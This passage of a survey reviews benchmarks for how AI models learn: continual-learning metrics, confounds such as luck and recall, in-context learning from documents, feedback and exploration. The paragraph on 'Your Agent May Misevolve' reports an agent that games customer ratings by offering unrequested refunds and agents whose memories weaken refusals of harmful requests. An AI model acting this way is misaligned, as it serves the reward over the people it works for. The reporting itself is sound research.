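Plasticity is therefore the average score on each task straight after the agent has worked on it. Forgetting is how much of that the agent has lost by the end. An invented agent with three tasks shows the calculation:

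| Tested after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Task 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Task 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Task 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The agent's plasticity is 0.8, the average of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. It lost 0.3 on task 1 and 0.1 on task 2, so its average forgetting is 0.2 and its stability is 0.8. The table also gives two kinds of transfer. Forward transfer compares the score on each task just before its turn with the score before any experience. That score rose from 0.3 to 0.4 for task 2 and from 0.3 to 0.5 for task 3, an average gain of 0.15. Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on earlier ones, which averages −0.2 here. It would be positive if work on a later bug helped the agent with an older one.

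Joshi and colleagues combine plasticity and stability in a harmonic mean, 2PS ÷ (P + S), which is high only if both are high. But this combined score does not measure learning alone. An agent with no memory that passes 60% of the tests on every task, whenever it attempts them, has a plasticity of 0.6. Its stability is 1 because it has learned nothing that it could forget. Its combined score is therefore 0.75, and only its forward transfer of zero shows that it has not learned.

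The retesting also takes a lot of computation, since a sequence of 50 tasks requires 1,275 separate tests. Joshi and colleagues have not shown that the measures work in practice, because problems with their testing software kept pass rates generally below 8.5% and made the results unreliable.

Asawa and colleagues also report stability and plasticity, but they mean something different by the words. Their tasks change partway through, as when the review database gets new table names. They divide the problems into those that open a new phase, where the system has only its older experience to go on, and all the others, where it has already had some feedback in the current phase:

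stability = share of problems that open a phase × their average gain ÷ (maximum score − average stateless score)

plasticity = share of all other problems × their average gain ÷ (maximum score − average stateless score)

The two terms add up to the normalised gain. "Stability" here measures whether old experience helps with new conditions, which is closer to what Joshi and colleagues call forward transfer. They use "stability" to mean whether the agent can still do the old tasks.

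The sizes of the two terms aren't directly comparable either. The poker task has 120 hands in five phases, so five hands determine its stability and 115 determine its plasticity. A system that gained equally on every hand would have a plasticity term 23 times as large as its stability term. Five hands are also a very small sample, and the system has no earlier experience when it plays the first.

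Transfer scores are informative only to the extent that the tasks have something in common. The bug fixes in *SWE-Bench-CL* are mostly dissimilar, with an average code overlap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent with low forward transfer may have had little to transfer. AgentCL, a 2026 framework by Shu and colleagues, addresses this by constructing sequences in which later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. It also includes ordinary sequences, where reuse is not guaranteed. Memory designs differed more clearly in plasticity on the constructed sequences than on the ordinary ones, which did little to separate good designs from bad.

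### What can look like learning

A score may rise or fall only because the later problems are easier or harder. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the success rate of a web-browsing agent with no memory over three series of tasks in their usual order. In two of them, the success rate began at around 75% and dropped below 40% after task 150. A slope fitted to these results would show a steep decline, even though the agent could not change.

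Subtracting a stateless run removes this effect, but task order also influences what a system learns. With tasks in the usual order, a memory method called ReasoningBank scored 1.5 percentage points above the agent without memory, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. With the tasks shuffled, it scored 4.5 points below that agent. Shuffling therefore controls for difficulty and also checks whether a result holds for more than one order. Asawa and colleagues reshuffle the problems within each phase where the task allows it, and average five runs.

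Luck is a bigger problem when a system gets several tries and only the best one counts. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, the system has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, even if it remembers nothing from earlier tries.

The control is to let the system retry with its memory wiped. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that had up to five attempts at each of 100 questions from HotPotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents. The agent's score rose from 36% after the first attempt to 49% after the fifth with written reflections on its failures, and from 36% to 50% without them, so the first gain isn't evidence that the agent learned from its mistakes. Both versions shared the same first attempt, so they started from identical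 failures.

Peak scores have the same weakness. *Learn2Play Bench* averages the peaks of separate trials, so peaks of 40, 60 and 80 give a score of 60 rather than 80. This reduces the effect of one lucky trial, but a lucky episode can still raise the peak within each trial. Even with no memory between episodes, Claude Opus 5 had an average peak of 53.4, compared with an average score of 36.6.

Repeated runs matter more for systems that learn, because a chance event early in a run can be stored in memory and affect everything after it. Ye and colleagues ran each configuration three times. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across their experiments, adding a memory method increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. The baseline needs repeated runs too. Asawa and colleagues ran their baseline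 only once for each system and task. Their published error margins on individual tasks are the same for gain as for reward, which implies that the margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline.

Extra computation can also be mistaken for learning. A system that reflects, takes notes and tries again does more computation than one that answers once, and it might have done equally well by using that computation for independent attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures performance with an Elo rating, as in chess, and proves that keeping the best of many independent attempts raises the rating in proportion to the logarithm of computation, so each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. A system that learns while working on a problem should improve faster than this baseline, as human contestants did but current coding agents did not.

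Equal budgets are hard to arrange because evaluators must decide what to count. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) compares a learning method with plain retrying on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The method solved 66.3% of the tasks with an average of 1.9 attempts each, and up to three plain retries solved 65.3% with a similar average. But the count of attempts excludes the computation that the method spends on reflecting, combining its lessons and training an add-on to the model. Giving the retries that much extra computation might have narrowed the one-point lead. The method also keeps its lessons for the next time the task comes up, an advantage that this comparison doesn't measure.

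Deliberate exploration also inflates measured learning, by lowering the early scores. Suppose a system could score 50 in a game right away, but it tests odd moves for two episodes, scoring 10 in each, and then scores 60 in the last two. Its first-to-last gain is 50, although practice improved its best play by only 10. Epoch AI's short run controls for this, since a model that knows both of its playthroughs count has no reason to sacrifice its score in either one.

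People can't take part in both runs as beginners, so Epoch AI subtracted each human player's better score in the first two playthroughs from their better score in the last two. The players knew that the early playthroughs would not count, which may have inflated their learning scores. Epoch AI checked the records and found nobody who treated an early playthrough as disposable, and it expects that beginners would have scored low anyway. Even so, human and model learning scores don't measure quite the same thing.

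An average gain over all problems has the opposite bias. The exploring system would score 10 in each of its first two episodes, against a stateless score of 50. That is a gain of −40 each time, and the system might need many good episodes to make up for it. Whichever measure evaluators choose, they should tell the system which attempts count.

Recall is the hardest false sign of learning to remove. A model may take three episodes to identify an unfamiliar-looking game as a version of one it met in training, then play a strategy it learned there. Its score jumps because of experience, but the experience only triggered recall of that strategy. Comparison with a stateless run can't rule this out, because the stateless system may never identify the game. The remedy is to invent new rules. In one *Learn2Play Bench* game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not, so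 prior knowledge of offices is misleading.

Even when a game's rules are new, a system may memorise a winning series of moves without understanding why it wins. *Learn2Play Bench* therefore changes the characters, objects or layout between episodes in half of its games, while keeping the underlying rule. A player that has learned only to pick the first dish on the menu, for example, can't rely on that move when the menu changes.

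## Tests that teach something new inside one prompt

An evaluator can largely rule out recall by including material in the prompt that could not have been in the model's training data, such as the rules of an invented game, and then setting tasks that depend on it. The model's score on the same tasks without the material is the baseline for measuring how much the material helped.

Ordinary few-shot prompts don't meet this standard, and early experiments suggested that they teach much less than they appear to.

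### What examples in a prompt do

Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models learn from how the examples in such prompts are paired with labels. The correct labels were replaced with random ones, and the test covered six language models, the largest being GPT-3, and up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions.

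Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, even though it should have destroyed the examples' benefit. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Using more than eight examples also added little, whether the labels were right or random.

Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues kept the labels but swapped the example texts for unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the label directly from the text. The models could already judge a review, and the examples mainly showed what kind of text was coming and which answers were allowed, as the five fixed examples in an MMLU prompt do.

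Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two things that might be going on. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the look of the examples and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between inputs and labels from the pairs themselves. If only recognition is at work, then

p(label | new input, example pairs) = p(label | new input, example inputs, example labels)

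where the right-hand side leaves out which label belongs to which input. Shuffling the labels among the examples would therefore make no difference to the prediction.

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so only recognizing the task could help. The third had no instructions and used arbitrary symbols as labels, such as 1 for negative and 0 for positive. They randomly reassigned the symbols for every test question because models tend to associate 0 with "negative".

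With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points better than guessing after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well as with ordinary labels. The finding by Min and colleagues therefore holds best for small models and short prompts, which made up most of their experiments. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) later found that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger.

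A model that infers from these prompts that 0 means a good review has learned a new symbol for a category it already had. Pan and colleagues accept that this could be an advanced form of recognition.

### From a few examples to hundreds

As models became able to handle longer inputs, researchers tried many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in one prompt. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues found diminishing returns as the prompt grows. That fits the results in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved log-linearly on nine of ten datasets. On a log-linear curve, going from 10 examples to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each further example adds less but the score keeps rising. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved less steadily.

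Hu and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt can also hurt performance. On mathematics problems, four small open models improved with the first examples, peaked and then got worse. The performance of two models built for very long inputs dropped sharply once the prompt held more than 900 examples. They attribute the declines to the difficulty of using long inputs. But these were ordinary mathematics problems, so the models may also have had little left to learn from the later examples.

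Much of the early many-shot work used classification tasks, where a model mainly has to learn which label goes with which input. *MIR-Bench* (2025) instead tests whether models can recognise complicated patterns from many examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) extends the many-shot method to mathematics and detective stories, and some of its examples include worked reasoning.

### A language from one grammar book

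Kalamang is a language with almost no presence on the web, so a model has to learn it from whatever the evaluator supplies. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues built a test around it called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). The model receives material from a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences with their translations. It then translates short sentences to and from Kalamang. Models that cannot take in the whole book can be given extracts of about 50,000 or 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

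In a Kalamang sentence about a dog eating a fish, the word for fish, *sor*, takes the ending *-at* because the fish is the object of the verb. A reader of the grammar book could learn this from the linguist's explanation of the ending, or from seeing it in enough translated sentences. Tanzer and colleagues took the models' success as a sign that the models could use a grammar book, but did not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the translated sentences.

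Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, split the book into its translated examples and its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, in words and short runs of characters, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Tokens |
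|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Translated examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Five closest examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

Adding the book's explanations to its examples did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, using the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than using only its examples, but this lead shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid the examples out more clearly with a word-by-word analysis. Choosing a few relevant examples for each sentence worked better still for translation into Kalamang, and used less than a hundredth of the text.

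On their own, the explanations improved translation scores over an empty prompt by 11.6 points into Kalamang and 14.8 into English. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. The explanations mention many Kalamang words, and the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well for every version they tried. The plain word list, which explains no grammar, did better than the explanations in both directions, which supports their reading. But this statistical fit can't exclude a small contribution from the grammar rules.

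Gemini did learn from the book, since its score for translating into Kalamang tripled. It seems to have learned words and phrases much more than grammar. The results were similar for Guarani, which it already knew somewhat. The whole book lowered its score for translating into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, and with the examples alone it was 25.8.

Translation may be a poor test of grammar, so Aycock and colleagues also had Gemini label the parts of Kalamang words with their meanings and functions. Gemini labelled 21.0% correctly when given the explanations, 45.4% with the examples, and 46.1% with the examples plus a compact list of the language's grammatical features. The last combination also did best at telling real sentences from scrambled ones. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammar if it comes in a suitable form. The evidence is weak, because the labelling test had only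 97 sentences and the 0.7-point lead over examples alone could easily be chance.

MTOB has other weaknesses. It has only 50 test sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy, and its original scoring method ignored word order. The grammar is also written for linguists, so a person trying to learn Kalamang from it would struggle too.

These scores come from a small 2024 model, and a stronger one might make better use of the explanations. But a higher score today would be harder to interpret, because a Kalamang dictionary is online and newer models may have trained on it. *Translation or Recitation?* (2026) attributes much of the variation in scores for such languages to exposure in training and overlap between training and test sentences. Testing a different language could avoid this problem. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025)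 uses Kanuri, which has many speakers but few digital resources.

### Invented laws and fictional manuals

The largest test of this design is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which a team from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026. It is separate from the similarly abbreviated Continual Learning Bench by Asawa and colleagues, which gives systems sequences of problems. *CL-bench* has 500 documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They altered other material, for instance by changing scientific definitions, or picked subjects too recent or obscure for a model to know well. Each document and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. The average input is 10,400 tokens.

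A model that attempted the tasks without the documents solved fewer than 1% of them. Almost all of the usual score therefore comes from having the documents, which is rare among tests in this field.

In one test, the prompt includes the manual for a fictional drone-delivery system. A user wants to fly hazardous cargo through gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that isn't in the manual. The model should refuse and write a safe alternative using the documented functions. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the function as nonexistent, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

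That answer failed because it met only two of the task's four criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and its judgements were more than 90% accurate when people checked 100 answers.

The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of tasks on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%. Giving GPT-5.1 more time to reason raised its score by only 2.5 points. Models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to work out the underlying rules from data or a simulated environment in the document.

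Dou and colleagues also classified the failures. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored something relevant in the document, 60% to 66% misapplied something, and 33% to 46% broke a formatting rule. The categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. Higher-scoring models ignored less of the document but misapplied it about as often as the others.

### How much of this is a failure to learn?

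Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, looked at the individual criteria behind these scores. In their own run, GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76% of the criteria. If it met each criterion independently with that probability, it would meet every criterion in only about 1% of average-length tasks, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some tasks. It failed 281 tasks by exactly one criterion each, and meeting those criteria would have raised its score to about 37%.

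Three-quarters of those single misses concerned what Zhong and colleagues call local specifications, which are rules in the document about what a valid answer must look like. For example, a document might require a particular warning label whenever an event number is missing from a log. A model that detects that the number is missing but leaves out the label still fails. Most of these rules can't be guessed from the user's request, but nearly all of them can be traced to the document.

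When Zhong and colleagues asked the model to list a task's rules before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of the rules that the markers would check. They then had the model write the list, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. With this procedure, GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of tasks. Shuffling the lists between tasks lowered the score below its original level, and a general self-critique with the same amount of computation brought no improvement, so the gain seems to come from the content of the right list.

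CL-bench scores combine at least two abilities: understanding new material and remembering to apply all of it. The second matters in practice, since a drone plan without airspace clearance is useless. But a score of 23.7% does not mean that GPT-5.1 failed to learn from three-quarters of the documents. Dou and colleagues have no human results, so it is also unclear how well people would do, though a careful reader might well miss one criterion in 16.

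The newest scores come from a sister test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses everyday material such as group chats, bank statements and fitness logs. Models again score close to zero without the material, and extra attempts soon stop helping. When the test came out in April 2026, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks and the average was 13.8%. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-Luna, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 in October. The four models averaged 14.6%, or 21.0% when first told to write down what the request required and what they needed to look up. The sample includes no model from Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show how much the best models have improved.

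In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation. The models met 81% of the criteria whose wording largely appeared in the final request, compared with 67% of the rest.

### Instructor, concept and experience

CL-bench tests learning from documents. Hu and colleagues cover more kinds of material with a framework that distinguishes between learning from an instructor, learning from concepts and learning from experience. They ran experiments on each before combining them in a benchmark called LearnArena.

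Hu and colleagues had one model teach another to solve mathematics problems. In one version the learner got only the solutions, and in the other it could also ask the instructor one question about each solution and get an answer. Learners that asked questions did better on all eight mathematics tests. On one test, a model with 32 billion weights improved on its untrained accuracy by 25.7% when it could ask questions and by 18.2% when it could not. However, the researchers trained the learners' weights on these exchanges, so this is in-weights learning. The learners that asked questions also had more text to train on, which could account for some of their advantage.

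In the concept experiments, models of different sizes played games such as checkers and poker against a fixed opponent, with or without a description of the rules and useful strategies in the prompt. The description made the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, play worse in every game, but usually helped models with 14 billion or more. Hu and colleagues conclude that learning from concepts emerges with model size. But in their logic and planning tasks, written hints tended to help smaller models more. On one set of logic puzzles, hints raised accuracy from 36% to 42% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 54% to 57% for one with 72 billion. Larger models may have already learned much of what the hints contain.

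One test of learning from experience puts records of up to three earlier games in the prompt. With these records, the smallest model's win rate at checkers fell from 30% to 11%, while the 32-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 60% to 80% at the board game Stratego and from 60% to 90% at a game of deception. Each win rate comes from only 20 matches, so the difference between 60% and 80% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The overall trend with model size is more believable than any single result.

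LearnArena supplies all three kinds of help together. Before each match, the model receives a summary of the rules, picks three of its earlier games, gets its opponent's advice on them and analyses them itself. GPT-4o had the highest average win rate of the ten models tested, about three in four. But the benchmark includes no matches without the help, so it can't show how much GPT-4o learned. Some of the games, such as tic-tac-toe, are also already familiar to any language model.

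### What the model never has to do

In MTOB and CL-bench, the evaluator decides what the model will learn from. Dou and colleagues put everything necessary in the document so that nobody can mistake a failed search for a failure to learn. As a result, the tests don't measure exploration. In MTOB, the model receives a finished grammar book, whereas a linguist documenting Kalamang has to decide which sentences to ask speakers about and could miss parts of the grammar by choosing badly.

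These tests also don't measure retention. About half of the tasks in CL-bench follow on from earlier tasks in the same conversation, but the document stays in the input, so the model never has to work without it. Nobody tells the model that its flight plan lacked airspace clearance, so its score doesn't show whether it would include the clearance on a second attempt.

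## Tests of whether feedback improves the next attempt

A model told that its flight plan lacks airspace clearance may add the clearance to that plan. It may also remember to include clearance in the next plan, for a different cargo and route. If nobody points out the mistake, the model may or may not think of a trial run that would expose it. These are separate abilities. Researchers test the first with repeated attempts at one problem, the second with feedback on some problems followed by a test on others, and the third with tasks in which the system chooses its own trials.

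### Fixing the answer at hand

Early experiments on self-correction had models review their own answers with no outside information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that this did not improve their answers to reasoning problems and sometimes made them worse. They also traced some earlier reports of success to experiments that used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

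Outside information helped more in *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which let 20 models use software tools over several turns and receive comments from GPT-4, which played the user. Each turn of tool use added 1 to 8 percentage points, and the comments added 2 to 17. The models that did best on a single turn did not always do best over several.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model can improve when the feedback is close to ideal. A solver model attempted a problem, and if its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini commented on the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for five of the nine problem sets, a worked solution. A filter removed the final answer from its comments. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the comments in its input, for up to ten rounds.

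The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. Their accuracy typically rose for two to four rounds and then flattened. Jiang and colleagues compared the solvers' accuracy with a target, their estimate of what a solver would score if it used all the feedback it received, allowing for faulty feedback. After ten rounds, the best solvers were still 15% to 25% below the target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no solver scored above 20% when the multiplication followed the rules of base 16, where 5 times 3 is F.

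More detailed feedback helped. With comments from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it learned only that its answers were wrong, a difference of eight problems out of the year's 30. On GPQA, Maverick finished at 96.5% with comments and 85.9% without them. The 85.9% is surprisingly low because GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that ruled out each rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice sets, Jiang and colleagues found that solvers kept returning to one or two options after learning that they were wrong.

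Another model, o4-mini, sorted the problems that Claude never solved by the cause of failure, and people who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its labels. In 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the problem set, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude didn't act on it. Poor feedback accounted for 25% to 31% of the failures on two sets of knowledge questions and for none on AIME.

Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations for this resistance, and none held up:

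- Solvers that were more confident in their first answer, judging by the probabilities they gave their own words, were no harder to correct.
- Questions about well-known people and things, as measured by Wikipedia page views, were not consistently easier or harder to correct than questions about obscure ones.
- Problems that needed more reasoning steps were hardly more resistant.
- Different solvers mostly got stuck on different problems.

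Making the solvers' output more random in each round barely helped. Having them generate 25 answers and discard those they had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. This method also partly replaces learning from feedback with eliminating wrong answers. The cause of the solvers' resistance to feedback remains unknown.

Those solvers date from 2024 and early 2025. A newer study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), had models revise the same answers with and without a user's feedback to measure what the feedback added. On 1,000 naturally occurring cases, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. The small model gained more percentage points but closed only 36% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 63% for the large one. This fits the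 correlation between initial ability and improvement reported in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*.

That study had eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, work on each problem for 20 rounds with their earlier attempts in view. In one condition they received no feedback. In another, they got a critique that the same model had written. In a third they got the truth: a right-or-wrong verdict or, for code, the results of running it on sample tests. The table gives the average accuracy in the best of the 20 rounds, in per cent:

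| Problems | No feedback | Own critique | Verdict or test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 89.1 |
| OmniMath (mathematics) | 65.2 | 67.5 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 72.6 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.0 | 81.0 | 99.5 |

All three conditions had the same number of rounds, so extra attempts alone don't explain the differences. The models' own critiques added 1 to 4 points on these tests, which suggests that models of this generation can benefit from reviewing their own work, as the models of 2023 generally could not. But they need to know enough to judge that work. On questions that required searching a collection of documents, most of the models did worse with self-critique than with no feedback.

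In the verdict column, the 99.5% on GPQA could come from elimination alone, since there are four options and 20 rounds. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so elimination can't explain the improvement there. But a verdict also lets a model keep its right answers and go on changing the others, so lucky guesses accumulate. Without a verdict, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

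An experiment with false verdicts shows how much some models gain from just trying again. GPT-5 mini peaked at 93.0% on AIME with true verdicts and at 91.7% when it was always told that it was wrong, a difference of less than one problem. False verdicts hurt o4-mini more. It peaked at 91.1% with its own critiques, at 83.3% when it was always told that it was wrong, and at 73.3% when it was always told that it was right. Gains also shrink in later rounds. Three smaller models gained an average of 16.7 points on AIME in the first 20 rounds and 2.2 in the next 30.

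### Carrying the lesson to another problem

A corrected answer is weak evidence of learning because the user's correction may contain most of the answer. Suppose a model writes 21 September 2026 in the company's date format as 26-I-21, and its user replies that September is J. The model can fix the date by changing one letter, even if it hasn't understood that the format skips I. Having it write a date in October tests whether it has. A model that understood will write K, but one that only stored the correction may write J, the tenth letter of the alphabet.

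To test whether a lesson carries over, evaluators must give feedback on some problems and score the system on others. *EvaLearn* does this within short sequences of related problems. It also compares feedback with ready-made solutions. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests carry-over with feedback that builds up over many tasks. It has about 20,000 cases from 11 public datasets of legal, academic and general tasks. Each experiment uses four-fifths of the selected cases for practice and one-fifth for testing.

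A language model that has the grading criteria plays the user and reacts to the answers on the practice cases. It may explain what is wrong, click "like" or "dislike", or copy the text. The system under test stores this feedback and then answers the test cases, for which it has received none. The main experiments used only written comments. People who compared simulated comments with human ones found them hard to tell apart.

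Ai and colleagues gave one small open model, Qwen3-8B, several kinds of memory. The simplest kept the records as they were and fetched those that best matched the new task. Three specialised systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) also reorganised what they stored. Systems with memory mostly beat the model on its own, but none of the specialised ones consistently beat simple retrieval. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model did best without memory.

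Developers built the specialised systems mainly to recall facts from long conversations, and on a dataset of that kind the systems outperformed simple keyword retrieval. Feedback is different, because a user's remark that a summary was too technical is useful only if the system writes plainer summaries from then on. Ai and colleagues argue that the specialised systems store such remarks as if they were ordinary facts. MemoryBench also supplies background documents for some tasks, so the lead over the model alone may not come entirely from feedback. Comparing the memory systems with each other is more informative, because they all received the same material.

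*Chain-of-Experience* includes a similar comparison. Three methods that supplied examples or lessons from previously solved problems averaged 62% to 64% across six benchmarks, while models that worked on each problem for 20 rounds without feedback averaged 66.8%. But the repeated attempts used far more tokens. On AIME, one of the three methods reached 74.7% with about 11,000 tokens, while the repeated attempts reached 74.1% with about 107,000. Carrying lessons between problems may therefore be more efficient even where it doesn't give the highest score.

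Larger models don't necessarily learn better from feedback. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025), a model questions a customer, recommends a product and receives written feedback, over ten episodes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat simple baselines, but none improved from one episode to the next. They also didn't ask more questions in later episodes, even though their recommendations remained far below the best possible.

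A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes agents that became less safe as they accumulated experience. In one example, a customer-service agent learns that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. If evaluators scored this agent by customer ratings, its learning curve would rise. To detect the problem, they would need a second measure that the feedback doesn't reward, such as whether each refund was justified. In the same study, accumulated memories could also make agents less likely to refuse harmful requests.

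### Choosing what to try

In the tests so far, the model receives feedback whether or not it looks for it. In a bandit test, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the result of the option it picked.

Suppose machine A pays out half the time and machine B pays out four times in five. A player who doesn't know this tries each machine once. There is a one in ten chance (0.5 × 0.2) that A pays and B doesn't. If that happens, a player who always picks the machine with the better average so far will stay with A forever, because A's average can never drop to B's zero. Over the next 100 plays, that player can expect 50 payouts instead of the 80 expected from B.

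Standard algorithms avoid this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that option. If A has paid out on 5 of 10 plays and B has failed on its only play, then t is 11. The value is 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19 for A and 0 + 2.19 = 2.19 for B, so the algorithm gives B another try.

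In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it was told to reason step by step and given a summary of each option's results prepared by outside software. The other set-ups may have failed partly because the models had to keep track of the results themselves.

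More recent models have shown the same preference for what has already worked. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), three models saw the results of ten random trials and then proposed further ones. Each proposal was close to the best trial so far, even when the prompt told the models to act as Bayesian optimisers, algorithms that take uncertainty into account. On physical design tasks, where good solutions are isolated and a search has to range widely, all three did worse than a standard search algorithm.

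A model can also choose good experiments without learning from any of them. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu had open models choose genetic and molecular experiments, and found that performance didn't change when they randomly shuffled the outcomes. As with the random labels in early few-shot experiments, whatever success the models had must have come from something other than the feedback, most likely prior knowledge.

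### Experiments with a limited budget

Real experiments cost money, so the number of trials matters as well as the final result. Pareto's *Introducing LEAPBench*, a company's account of its own benchmark, describes 55 tasks in which a language model has 30 attempts to find a good design. Most come from biology, such as choosing the conditions for growing cells, and ten from education research. A statistical model trained on published results predicts how each proposed design would turn out and returns a single number, so no laboratory is involved.

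LEAPBench scores the best result so far by its final value and by the area under its curve over all 30 attempts. Suppose each of two systems has a best result that stays at 0.5 until it finds a design that scores 0.9, one on its 7th attempt and the other on its 27th. Both finish at 0.9, but averaged over the 30 attempts, the first gets (6 × 0.5 + 24 × 0.9) ÷ 30 = 0.82 and the second gets (26 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.55.

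In *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the choice of scoring method changed which of twelve models came first on 25 of the 55 tasks. On many of the biology tasks, the two winners' final results were within 1% of each other, but the model that won when scored by area under the curve reached its best design after a median of 7 attempts, compared with 15 for the other winner.

An excellent first guess also raises the area, so LEAPBench includes a version that removes scientific names and shows the model only unlabelled variables. This version compares each model with GP-UCB, an algorithm that extends the UCB idea by using known results to predict those of similar, untried designs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, beating GP-UCB on 64% of tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B beat it on 11%. No model won significantly more than half, which suggests that leading models given only numbers learn at best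 about as efficiently as an established algorithm.

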